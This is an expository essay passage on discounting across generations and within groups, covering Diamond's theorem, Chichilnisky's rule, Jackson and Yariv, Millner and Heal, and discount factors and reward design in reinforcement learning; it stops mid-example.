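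Discounting also affects choices that require no sacrifice from the present generation. For example, two ways to store nuclear waste might be equally cheap, but one will leak and kill one person in 100 years, while the other will leak and kill 300 people in 500 years. With δ at 1.5%, a planner would choose the second.

### Futures without end

Arrow's stronger objection, which he took from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, is that impartiality leads to contradictions if the future never ends. A planner can't compare endless futures by adding up utilities, because the total is infinite whether every generation has a utility of 1 or 2. Economists therefore try to rank whole streams, which are endless lists with one utility for each generation.

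Peter Diamond, who also made the coin-toss objection to Harsanyi, proved in 1965 that no complete and transitive ranking of streams can meet all of these conditions:

- *Strong Pareto.* If one stream is at least as good for every generation and better for at least one, it is better.
- *Finite anonymity.* Rearranging the utilities of finitely many generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.
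- *Continuity.* Tiny changes in utility can't cause a jump in the ranking. If streams that are all exactly as good as A come closer and closer to B, so that the largest gap for any generation shrinks to zero, then B is no better than A.

Two streams show the conflict:

A = 0, ½, 1, ⅓, ⅔, 1, ¼, ½, ¾, 1, …

B = 1, ½, 1, ⅓, ⅔, 1, ¼, ½, ¾, 1, …

After the first generation, both streams repeatedly climb to 1, first in steps of 1/2, then in steps of 1/3, then 1/4, and so on forever. B is better by strong Pareto because its first generation has 1 instead of 0.

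Somewhere in A, ten generations in a row have 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1. Suppose the first generation in A takes the 1 from the last of these ten. Each of the ten then drops by 0.1, so the one that had 1 gets 0.9, and the one that had 0.1 gets the first generation's 0. This only rearranges the utilities of eleven generations, so the new stream is exactly as good as A. But no generation's utility differs from its utility in B by more than 0.1. Doing the same with the run that climbs in hundredths gives a stream within 0.01 of B. Streams exactly as good as A therefore come as close to B as we like, so by continuity B is no better than A, which contradicts strong Pareto.

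A planner who discounts avoids the contradiction by giving up anonymity. But if utilities have upper and lower limits, any positive δ avoids it, even a billionth of a percent, so the theorem gives no support to a rate such as 1.5%.

### Rankings that nobody can write down

We could drop continuity, which is a technical condition, but that isn't enough if we also want to give each stream a numerical score. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) sets out Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra's 2003 result that no scoring function can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if each generation can have only two levels of utility.

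The proof is a counting argument. We label each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, the stream S(t) gives a utility of 1 to generations whose fraction is below t, and 0 to all others. Raising one more generation from 0 to 1 must increase the score, so there is a gap on the number line between the old score and the new one. A stream with a higher threshold has infinitely many extra 1s, so it also scores higher than the improved version of S(t), which we can show by swapping two generations' utilities if necessary. The gaps for different thresholds therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction of its own, so there can't be more gaps than fractions. But there is a gap for every real number between 0 and 1, and there are more of these than fractions.

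In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete ranking without scores can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but his proof doesn't show how to construct one. Proofs of this kind start with the partial ranking that the conditions determine, then use a lemma that any such ranking can be extended to a complete one.

William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed that this gap can't be filled. Anyone who had such a ranking could use it to define a set whose existence mathematicians can prove only with the axiom of choice or a similar principle. This axiom allows infinitely many choices to be made at once without a rule for making them. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) explains that Zame used sets with no well-defined size, while Lauwers used "non-Ramsey" sets, which are named after a different theorem of Ramsey's.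 A planner would therefore know that an impartial ranking exists but have no formula for applying it.

Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, weaken the Pareto condition so that it applies only if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. If utility comes in steps of 1, 2, 3 and so on, they can write down a rule that meets both this condition and anonymity. The rule ranks the stream with fewer generations at level 1 higher, breaks ties by counting those at level 2, and continues upwards. If two streams are tied up to a level where each has infinitely many generations, they count as equally good. That makes 1, 2, 1, 2, … equal to 1, 100, 1, 100, …, although every other generation is far better off in the second stream. If utility can take any value between 0 and 1, no scoring function meets both conditions.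 Complete rankings that meet both still exist, but nobody can construct one.

### Overtaking, and giving weight to the limit

Another option is to leave some streams unranked. Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is better than another if its running total is ahead from some generation onwards. B beats A in this way. But the criterion can't rank these two:

C = 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

D = 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

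The running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 for C and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 for D, so the lead changes with every generation. Adam Jonsson and Mark Voorneveld propose comparing discounted totals as the discount factor, γ, approaches 1. C's discounted total exceeds D's by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which shrinks to zero, so the two streams are equally good by this criterion. The criterion still leaves other pairs unranked.

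Chichilnisky and colleagues object that incomplete criteria can lead to unpredictable choices as a plan unfolds. These criteria also don't determine how infinitely many generations should share one cake. If each extra piece of cake adds less wellbeing than the last, spreading the cake more thinly is always better, but dividing it equally among all generations leaves each with nothing.

Graciela Chichilnisky's own rule gives up anonymity but keeps a complete ranking. She calls ordinary discounting a "dictatorship of the present", because whenever it favours one stream over another, there is some date after which no change could reverse the result. A rule that considers only the long-run level of utility would be a dictatorship of the future. She combines the two:

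(1 − ω) × discounted total + ω × long-run level

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1. If utility never settles at one level, the long-run level is an average, weighted by ω, of the highest and lowest levels that utility keeps approaching.

For example, suppose every generation has a utility of 2, but any one generation can accept 0 so that all later ones have 3. With γ = ½, the discounted total is 4 if nobody makes the sacrifice and 3 if the first generation does, so the sacrifice is worse under ordinary discounting. Under Chichilnisky's rule with ω = 0.6, the score is 2.8 without the sacrifice and 3 if the first generation makes it. But the score is 3.2 if the second generation makes it, 3.3 if the third does, and closer to 3.4 the longer people wait. As with the splurge, postponing the sacrifice always gives a higher score, but if every generation postpones it, the score is only 2.8.

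### The chance that there is no future

Chichilnisky and colleagues think a planner can solve the problem of endless futures by allowing for human extinction. With a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, humanity would last about another 1,000 years on average. They prove that expected total utility is finite if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each person's utility has upper and lower limits. A planner can then add up everyone's utility, weighting each generation by the probability that it will exist.

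The calculation looks like discounting with δ at 0.1%, but later generations get less weight only because they are less likely to exist. Anyone who does live in 500 years counts in full, and if the risk of extinction falls, later generations get more weight. Parfit preferred to leave this risk out of the discount rate and include it directly in the expected gains and losses. Beard and Kaczmarek see this as partly a dispute about words, and are willing to include the background risk in δ. But if a policy itself makes extinction more likely, they would count all the wellbeing that extinction would prevent as a loss from that policy.

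## Groups whose members discount at different rates

People who know all these arguments still disagree about how much later wellbeing should count, and groups have to make decisions anyway. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) imagine a two-person household, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. The household adds up their discounted utilities and chooses the option with the higher total.

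Suppose each of them can have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. Having 10 today is worth 10 + 10 = 20. Waiting is worth 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the earlier one is worth 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8 = 13 and the later one 15 × 0.5² + 15 × 0.8² = 13.35, so they plan to wait. But when the day comes, they face the original choice and take the 10.

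Neither of them has changed their mind, since Patience always wants to wait and Constantine never does. On the day itself, she gains 2 units from waiting and he loses 2.5. Seen from a day earlier, her gain counts for 1.6 and his loss for only 1.25, because he discounts more steeply.

Real couples may differ in a similar way. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live for about 50% longer than he can, which gives her more reason to save.

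Any weighted sum has this effect if people share a utility function but discount at different rates. The household's effective discount factor is 0.65 between today and tomorrow, 0.68 over the next day and 0.72 over the day after, and keeps rising towards 0.8. The household is therefore present-biased, although neither member is. If a large population had discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a payoff t periods away would be 1/(1 + t), a standard formula for present bias. An economist who studied only the average could wrongly conclude that individuals were present-biased.

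### Why a compromise discount factor fails

The household could become consistent by using a single discount factor of 0.65, halfway between its members'. But this conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose someone offers to give each of them 42 extra units of utility today and 100 the day after tomorrow, in return for 130 tomorrow:

| | Discount factor | Value of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Constantine | 0.5 | 42 − 65 + 25 = 2 |
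| Patience | 0.8 | 42 − 104 + 64 = 2 |
| Compromise | 0.65 | 42 − 84.5 + 42.25 = −0.25 |

Constantine accepts the offer mainly for what he gets today, and Patience accepts it mainly for what she gets at the end. But a planner who uses the compromise discount factor turns it down.

Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such an offer for any discount factor that lies between the members' factors but matches none of them. If the planner's factor is higher or lower than everyone's, two periods are enough. A planner with a factor of 0.9 would give up 10 units today for 11.5 tomorrow, which is worth only 9.2 to Patience and less to Constantine. The planner's discount factor must therefore equal some member's, and Jackson and Yariv use a longer construction to show that the planner's utility function must match that member's too. If everyone has a different discount factor, any rule that has a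 smooth utility function, respects unanimity and is time-consistent in their sense must be a dictatorship.

The result resembles Mongin's theorem, with discount factors in place of probabilities. Pitis has proved a version for artificial agents. According to Alcalá's *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2018), Stéphane Zuber proved a related theorem for people who each have their own consumption.

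The theorem applies to streams of payoffs. If the household only has to compare single rewards on known dates, a discount factor of 0.65 never overrules a unanimous preference. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) extends this to single rewards that arrive at uncertain dates. Suppose a reward is equally likely to come today or in two days. For Patience, this is as good as getting it for certain in 0.89 days, and for Constantine, in 0.68 days. The group can average the two figures and treat the reward as arriving in 0.78 days. Mu and colleagues prove that such averaging respects unanimity and gives consistent choices, but the group no longer maximises expected discounted utility.

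Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose Ann cares only about today, Bob's discount factor is ½, and Carol doesn't discount at all. They can choose between three plans, each of which gives everyone the same utility on each of three days:

| Utility on each day | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

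Ann and Carol vote to replace 10, 10, 10 with 11, 4, 16. Ann and Bob then vote for 12, 4, 13, and Bob and Carol vote to go back to 10, 10, 10. Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group of three or more voters shares a utility function and no majority of them has the same discount factor, there are always some plans that produce a cycle. Cycles disappear only if the available plans are severely limited, for example if any two of them differ only by moving consumption earlier or later.

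### Planners in the laboratory

To see how people handle such conflicts, Jackson and Yariv asked 60 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles to act as planners and make 38 choices for groups of three. Each choice could affect other participants' pay but not the planner's own. Nobody had to wait for money. Instead, the researchers assigned group members different discount factors and showed the planners what each option was worth to each member.

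In one case, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got the same amount whatever the planner chose. An immediate payment was worth 105 to each of the first two, while a later one was worth 32 to the less patient member and 144 to the more patient one. Delaying both payments by one period reduced these values to 21 and 95 for the earlier payment and 6 and 130 for the later one. The total was higher for the earlier payment before the delay (210 against 176), but higher for the later payment after it (136 against 116). More than a third of the planners switched from the earlier payment to the later one.

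Over several such pairs of choices, three quarters of the planners were present-biased and only one of the 60 was consistent. Just under a third seemed to care only about total payoffs, while the rest also disliked inequality.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the experiment did not test time consistency. The planners made one-off choices and had no chance to revise a plan after its first part had happened.

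### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Millner and Heal have a similar objection to the theorem itself, which they say combines properties that the economist Tjalling Koopmans had kept apart. In 1960 Koopmans showed that constant discounting follows from two main axioms and some technical ones:

- *Independence.* If two plans give the same payoffs in some periods, changing those shared payoffs doesn't affect which plan is better. How much someone values extra Spam at dinner, compared with extra Spam at breakfast, can't depend on how much they had at lunch.
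- *Stationarity.* If two plans start with the same payoff, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period doesn't affect which plan is better. Someone who would rather watch the first *Star Wars* film than the second must also prefer watching the first film twice to watching one after the other.

Independence makes the value of a plan a sum of separate amounts for each period. Stationarity makes the weights shrink by the same proportion every period. (Ahmed's "stationarity" is time invariance, a different property.)

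Both axioms are about preferences on a single date, while time consistency and time invariance relate preferences on different dates. Suppose A and B are two plans that can start on either Monday or Tuesday, and that Monday is the same under both plans if they start on Tuesday:

- Under stationarity, the group's choice on Monday is the same whether the plans start on Monday or Tuesday.
- Under time consistency, the group's choice between plans that start on Tuesday is the same on Monday and on Tuesday.
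- Under time invariance, the group's choice between plans that start at once is the same on Monday and on Tuesday.

Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose the group is stationary and time-consistent. Suppose also that on Monday it prefers A if the plans start at once. By stationarity, on Monday it also prefers A if the plans start on Tuesday. By time consistency, it still prefers A when Tuesday comes. Its preference between plans that start at once is therefore the same on both days, as time invariance requires.

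Constantine and Patience's household isn't stationary. On Monday, it would choose 10 units that day over 15 on Tuesday, but it would also choose 15 on Wednesday over 10 on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, the household can wait as it planned, which gives up time invariance, or take the 10 as it would have done on Monday, which gives up time consistency. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes stationarity and assumes time invariance, so their theorem doesn't cover groups that give up time invariance.

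### Weights that depend on the date

The household can keep to its plan if it multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor every day. If both weights are 1 on Monday, then on Tuesday they are 0.5 for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience. Taking 10 units on Tuesday then scores 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8 = 13. Waiting is worth 7.5 to him and 12 to her, so it scores 7.5 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.8 = 13.35. These are the same totals as on Monday, so the household waits. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent only if its weights change in this way.

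The changing weights are equivalent to fixed weights on everything each person experiences from the first day onwards, including what they have already enjoyed. So they may be less unfair to Constantine than they seem, even though Patience's utility counts about 110 times as much as his after ten days.

Millner and Heal illustrate this with identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner divides it equally, but Ada is impatient and spends her share much faster than Bertha. When they are 70, a time-invariant planner would ignore the past and give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. A time-consistent planner would leave the savings alone, which most people would probably find fairer.

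Alcalá shows that the same weights can result from an efficient agreement between people who own capital together and share what it produces. Millner and Heal discuss some evidence from real households. In a 2014 study, Adams and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that households act as if everyone had the same discount factor, and a model with changing weights fitted the spending data much better.

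Time invariance is more realistic when different people make each decision. Suppose a country finds enough oil to last for generations. In every generation, some citizens want to extract it quickly and others want to leave more for later. Each generation will probably give its own citizens' views the usual weight, whatever their grandparents decided. This is a prediction about politics, and Millner and Heal don't claim that the resulting decisions are fair to later generations.

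When later groups can change a plan, each group has to predict what its successors will do. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal describe a series of committees that each decide only how much to consume now. Suppose each committee has three members, whose preferred values of δ are 1%, 2% and 6%, and whose utility is the logarithm of consumption. If the committees maximise a weighted sum of their members' discounted utilities, with weights that give each member an equal stake in a constant stream of utility, they act like a single planner with a δ of 3%. If they vote on current consumption, they act like the median member, whose δ is 2%. A majority prefers the result of voting, which also gives each committee a higher weighted sum. Maximising the sum gives a worse result because each committee chooses its best response to later committees but can't make them follow the plan it thinks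 best.

### Why the lowest rate matters most in the long run

Experts disagree greatly about how much payoffs in the distant future are worth today. Millner and Heal calculate that, assuming 2% growth, one economist in the 2018 survey would value $1 million in a century at $1 million today, while another would value it at about $2.

A group that averages its members' valuations ends up with a discount rate that falls over time. Suppose it gives equal weight to two people who discount a benefit of $1 million at 1% and 7% a year. The effective rate is the single constant rate that would give the same value as the average:

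| Years until the benefit | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905,000 | $508,000 | $707,000 | 3.5% |
| 50 | $608,000 | $34,000 | $321,000 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $370,000 | $1,150 | $185,000 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $137,000 | $1.33 | $68,000 | 1.35% |

For a benefit 200 years away, the value at 7% is almost zero, so the average is about half the value at 1%. This halving has less effect on the yearly rate when it is spread over more years, so the effective rate approaches 1% as the period gets longer. If the group averaged the rates instead, it would discount at 4% and value the same benefit at only $392.

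In 2001, Martin Weitzman applied this kind of averaging to a survey of economists. Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser found in 2005 that the discount rate also changes over time in a group that shares its consumption efficiently. Impatient members take larger shares early on and smaller shares later, so the patient members' preferences increasingly determine how the group values later consumption.

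Averaging is easier to defend when the disagreement is about facts. If a planner doesn't know how fast the economy will grow, later evidence may justify a change of plan. When people agree on the facts but differ in patience, waiting brings no new evidence, and the group changes its plan only because it has become more impatient as the date approached.

When a group averages its members' valuations, the most patient member almost completely determines the exchange rate between a benefit in 200 years and one in 201 years, but the average value of each benefit still depends on how many patient members there are. If only one person in a hundred discounts at 1% and the rest at 7%, the average value of $1 million in 200 years is about $1,370, compared with $137,000 if the patient person decided alone. The impatient members also lose very little by their own standards, because they hardly care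 about benefits that far away. If the group later decides again with the same weights, the impatient members regain their influence over whatever is close at that point.

Equal weights are more questionable. A benefit of one unit a year forever is worth 101 units to the person who discounts at 1% and about 15 to the one who discounts at 7%. Equal weights therefore give the patient person a much larger stake. Millner and Heal suggest making the weights proportional to the discount rates, which gives the two people roughly equal stakes. The patient person's weight then falls from ½ to ⅛, and the average value of $1 million in 200 years falls from $68,000 to $17,000.

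### Counting every generation

In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) look for a planner who has a constant discount factor but gives everyone some weight. They weaken the Pareto principle so that the planner must follow a unanimous preference only if every later generation shares it. If everyone alive today wanted to use up the environment, the planner could refuse because people in the future would object.

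To see how this works, suppose each generation consists of one person, who lives for one period and discounts later generations' consumption by a factor of 0.8. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner must maximise a weighted sum of all the generations' values. A planner with a discount factor of 0.9 can do this as follows:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, weight 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
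| Second generation, weight 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Third generation, weight 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The zeros appear because people don't care about consumption before their own time. Each new generation therefore adds weight to its own period and later ones, which makes the planner more patient than any single generation. A discount factor of 0.7 would require a weight of −0.1 on the second generation, so the Pareto principle rules it out.

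Suppose each generation includes a Constantine, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a Patience, with 0.8. If they have the same tastes and the future is finite, the planner's discount factor only has to be above 0.5. But if Constantine cares only about concerts and Patience only about parks, it must be above 0.8. The planner gives concerts and parks the same relative weights in every period, so both must lose value at the same rate. The first Patience alone values parks in the second period at 0.8 of their value in the first, and the next Patience adds to that value.

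Feng and Ke prove that the planner must generally be more patient than the most patient member if the future is long enough and nobody's utility function is a weighted combination of other people's. Even tiny differences in taste are enough for this result, and if the future is infinite, it holds even for people with identical tastes. They think this justifies using a pure rate of time preference close to zero.

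However, the result is the same no matter how few people are patient. If one person in a million has a δ of 0.1%, the planner's δ must be below 0.1%, even if that person gets very little weight. This is more extreme than averaging, where a small patient minority has a small effect on the value of a distant benefit. The result also depends on requiring one constant discount factor, which forces the planner to add weight for later generations until every kind of good loses value at the same rate.

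### Using the least favourable discount rate

Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique study three ways to use a whole set of discount rates. Under the first, a planner calls one plan better than another only if it is better at every rate in the set. Under the second, the planner takes a weighted average of each plan's values at the different rates. Under the third, the planner is cautious and judges each plan by the weights that give it the lowest average. If any weights are allowed, that average is the plan's value at whichever single rate makes it lowest.

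For example, take the rates 1% and 7%, and scale the values so that a constant utility of 10 is always worth 10:

| Utility each year | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 for 20 years, then 12 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 12 for 20 years, then 8 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

Requiring agreement at every rate leaves the three plans unranked. The average favours an early sacrifice, while the cautious rule favours keeping utility constant. Millner and Heal point out that the cautious rule doesn't require choosing exact weights and follows from several axioms, including one that favours equality between generations.

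But this caution can block very good investments. The planner uses a 7% discount rate to judge a proposal to consume less now and more later, so even a huge benefit in 200 years might not justify a small sacrifice today. For a proposal to consume more now and less later, the planner uses 1%. The planner therefore judges each proposal at the rate least favourable to it, which protects equality over time but makes it hard to say how much the planner values the future in general.

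### Planners who might change their minds

Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, doesn't combine everyone's views into one. Each planner keeps their own view but accepts that they may hold a different one in future, and gives weight to what they would then value. An earlier version of the paper, Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, describes the simplest case, in which planners have one of two views:

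V₁ = U₁ + γ₁ × (w₁V₁′ + (1 − w₁)V₂′)

V₂ = U₂ + γ₂ × (w₂V₂′ + (1 − w₂)V₁′)

V₁ is total welfare as a planner with view 1 judges it, U₁ is that planner's utility for this year's consumption, and γ₁ is their discount factor. V₁′ and V₂′ are welfare next year, as planners with views 1 and 2 will judge it. The weight w₁ is how much view 1 will count in judging next year's welfare, and we can think of it as the chance that the planner won't change their mind within a year.

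Suppose the two planners agree about utility, their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.93, and both weights are ½. Each planner uses their own factor for the first year. For every later year, each gives the two views equal weight and so uses the average factor, 0.96. The patient planner's weight on utility in year s is 0.99 × 0.96^(s−1), and the impatient planner's is 0.93 × 0.96^(s−1). Their weights on utility in 100 years differ by only 6%. If neither would ever consider changing their mind, each would use their own factor every year, and the patient planner's weight would be about 520 times the impatient planner's.

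The planners still agree on a long-run rate if they think a change of mind is unlikely, but the agreed rate is lower:

| Yearly chance of changing views | Long-run rate for both planners |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |

This is because the weight on a distant year is the average over every possible series of planners between now and then, with each planner discounting by their own factor for one year. If views change often, nearly every series contains a similar mixture of patient and impatient planners, but if changes are rare, a few series consist almost entirely of patient planners and contribute most of the average. Weitzman's method corresponds to the extreme case in which nobody ever changes their mind. As the chance of a change gets smaller, the long-run rate gets closer to the patient planner's own rate, but the two planners take longer to agree on it.

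Millner proves that the agreement holds with more than two views and when looking more than one year ahead. The agreement also extends to the discount rate for money, since planners with different values of η agree on the long-run effect of growth. If consumption keeps growing, the lowest η determines that effect.

Millner used survey answers from 173 economists to calculate how much their recommendations would converge. Even if each economist gave 90% of the weight to their own view, the range of recommended discount rates for periods longer than 50 years would shrink to less than an eighth of its original size. *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (Jaakkola and Millner, 2022) applied the idea to the social cost of carbon. If planners expected to change their views about once every 40 years, the range of recommended costs would narrow by a factor of five.

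These calculations show what would happen if the experts accepted Millner's assumption, but they may not accept it. Even if planners agree on a long-run rate, they may have no good reason to think it is the right one. The rates in the table depend heavily on a guess about how often people change their minds. A million dollars in 200 years is worth about $110,000 today at the lowest of the three rates, but less than $300 at the highest.

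A deeper problem is whether a planner should give weight to views that seem mistaken. Suppose a planner agrees with Sidgwick that the date of someone's happiness doesn't matter. If a better argument might change the planner's mind, it makes sense to give some weight to the view they would then hold. This makes much less sense if the change might come from political pressure or laziness, just as someone who expects to be drunk tonight doesn't usually plan the evening around what they will want then.

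Millner respects future planners' views to avoid paternalism, which would impose someone else's values on them. But planners' decisions may harm other people. If a present planner values the wellbeing of people in 2300 less because officials in 2100 may be impatient, those people have a complaint that has nothing to do with paternalism towards officials. Taxpayers alive today could object in the same way if a planner who favours a high discount rate takes more money from them only because a future planner might be more patient.

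## Discount factors in the objectives of AI systems

Economists who argue about discounting know that they are choosing a discount rate, but developers of AI systems often choose one while trying to solve a technical problem. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor, γ, is useful even to someone who has no view about patience.

A discount factor (γ) below 1 keeps total rewards finite in tasks that never end. It can also account for the chance that a task will stop. If each step carries a 1% risk of ending the task, the probability of reaching a reward 100 steps away is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a γ of 0.99 weights the reward by that probability. Discounting also makes learning more stable, because distant rewards depend on many uncertain events along the way. Moghimi, Coache and Ku explain in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) that a γ close to 1 can make training slow and unstable.

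Whatever the reason for choosing γ, training then favours behaviour that suits someone with that degree of patience. Engineers summarise its effect by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), beyond which rewards soon stop mattering much. Suppose the household robot makes one decision a day and Alice's tomatoes take 120 days to ripen:

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 120 days away | Dinners that the garden must be worth |
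|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 0.0003% | 310,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 30% | 3.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 89% | 1.1 |

A programmer who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9 because training keeps failing has also, in effect, decided against the garden.

The horizon also depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.999 gives a horizon of nearly three years with one decision a day, but only about 17 minutes with one decision a second. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that small changes in γ can have large effects. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant stream of rewards worth 11% more.

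### A risk of unknown size

A constant γ correctly accounts for a risk only if the risk is constant and known. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) imagine a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million now, since the stranger may not come back. But many of the same people would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365, since if the stranger is still keeping promises after a year, one more day probably adds little risk.

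Fedus and colleagues build on a 1998 result by Peter Sozou. If the risk per step is unknown but follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that larger risks are less likely, the chance that a reward t steps away will arrive is 1/(1 + kt). Discounting rewards by this chance is called hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves the reward's value, but the tenth reduces the remaining value by only an eleventh.

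Such an agent needn't reverse its plans. If it plans to wait on day 365 and the offer is still open then, it has learned that the risk is probably small, so it still waits. Its preferences are time-consistent, but they are not time-invariant because they depend on how long the offer has lasted.

### When one constant is enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences can be represented this way.

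They start with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for each step as the amount it adds to the history's utility. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, but developers usually want a Markovian reward, which depends only on the latest step.

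A Markovian reward requires one more axiom. Adding the same first step to two histories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor that can depend only on that step. This factor is the step's discount factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a Markovian reward.

Simple goals can violate the extra axiom. Suppose Alice wants the robot to water the tomatoes once a day, in the morning or the evening. She wants it to water them in the evening exactly when it didn't do so in the morning. What the robot does in the morning can therefore reverse her preference about the evening, and no discount factor between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal. The usual remedy is to include in the robot's description of its situation whether it has already watered the tomatoes.

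Other goals violate expected utility theory itself. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest service whose average safety score is at least zero. Route A scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, while route B scores 3 for speed and −1 for safety. Only A meets the safety limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose each route has a 50% chance of being replaced by a slow, very safe trip that scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. Both options now meet the limit on average, and B is faster on average, so the firm prefers B. This violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing both routes with the same third trip should not change the choice. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such limits don't always reduce to a single reward.

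Even when the axioms hold, the discount factor may have to vary. In Pitis's 2019 example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can step down one level at a time but can't climb back up. From the middle path, stepping down at once is worth 80 and stepping down one stride later is worth 70. From the high path, starting down at once is worth 70 and starting one stride later is worth 60.

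With a constant γ, each stride along the middle path must bring a reward of 70 − 80γ, so staying on it forever is worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ). By the same reasoning, staying on the high path forever is worth (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ). The high path is therefore worth 10 less than the middle path for any constant γ, but the agent values it 50 more. All the numbers fit if the middle path has a discount factor of 0.875 and a reward of 0 per stride, and the high path has a discount factor of 0.5 and a reward of 25 per stride.

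Pitis derives this more flexible kind of discounting from seven axioms. The factor may depend on the situation and the action, and may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as rewards far enough ahead count for little. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) similarly conclude that a plain sum of rewards is enough only if preferences satisfy an extra additivity axiom. Otherwise, each step needs a multiplier as well as a reward.

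A constant γ can still describe the best behaviour. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the best policy its true value and correctly values any single departure from it. A developer could in principle choose γ for technical reasons and adjust the rewards to compensate. But this requires knowing the true values in advance, and the adjusted rewards may still misrank inferior policies, as in the cliff example. This matters in practice because training often stops short of the best policy.

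### One machine, two degrees of patience

The 2019 result concerns a single set of preferences. In the 2023 paper that introduced the household robot, Pitis asks whether a machine can combine several, and starts from four premises:

1. *Expected utility.* Each principal's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so do the machine's.
2. *Dynamic consistency.* If two plans begin with the same action, each party ranks them the same way before and after taking it.
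3. *Pareto indifference.* If every principal finds two plans equally good, so does the machine.
4. *Differing discount factors.* The principals may have any discount factors, and each principal has some influence on the machine.

Pitis proves that no machine can satisfy all four if its preferences depend only on the present situation and not on how it arose.

Suppose a machine serves Alice and Bob. By Harsanyi's theorem, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Take two plans that start with the same action, and suppose that from tomorrow Bob will find them equally good while Alice will prefer the first by 10 units. Today, Alice prefers the first plan by 10 × γ_A, where γ_A is her discount factor. Because Bob is indifferent, the strength of the machine's preference is proportional to Alice's, so the machine must use her discount factor. By the same argument, two plans that differ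 only for Bob require it to use his. It can't do both unless the two factors are equal.

Pitis concludes that the combined reward must depend on history, even if each principal's own reward doesn't. Jackson and Yariv's household resolves its conflict in the same way, by giving up time invariance.

### The Procrastinator's Peril

The two sets of preferences can also belong to one person. In an example that Pitis calls the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent chooses between work and play every day. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work brings a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

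| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

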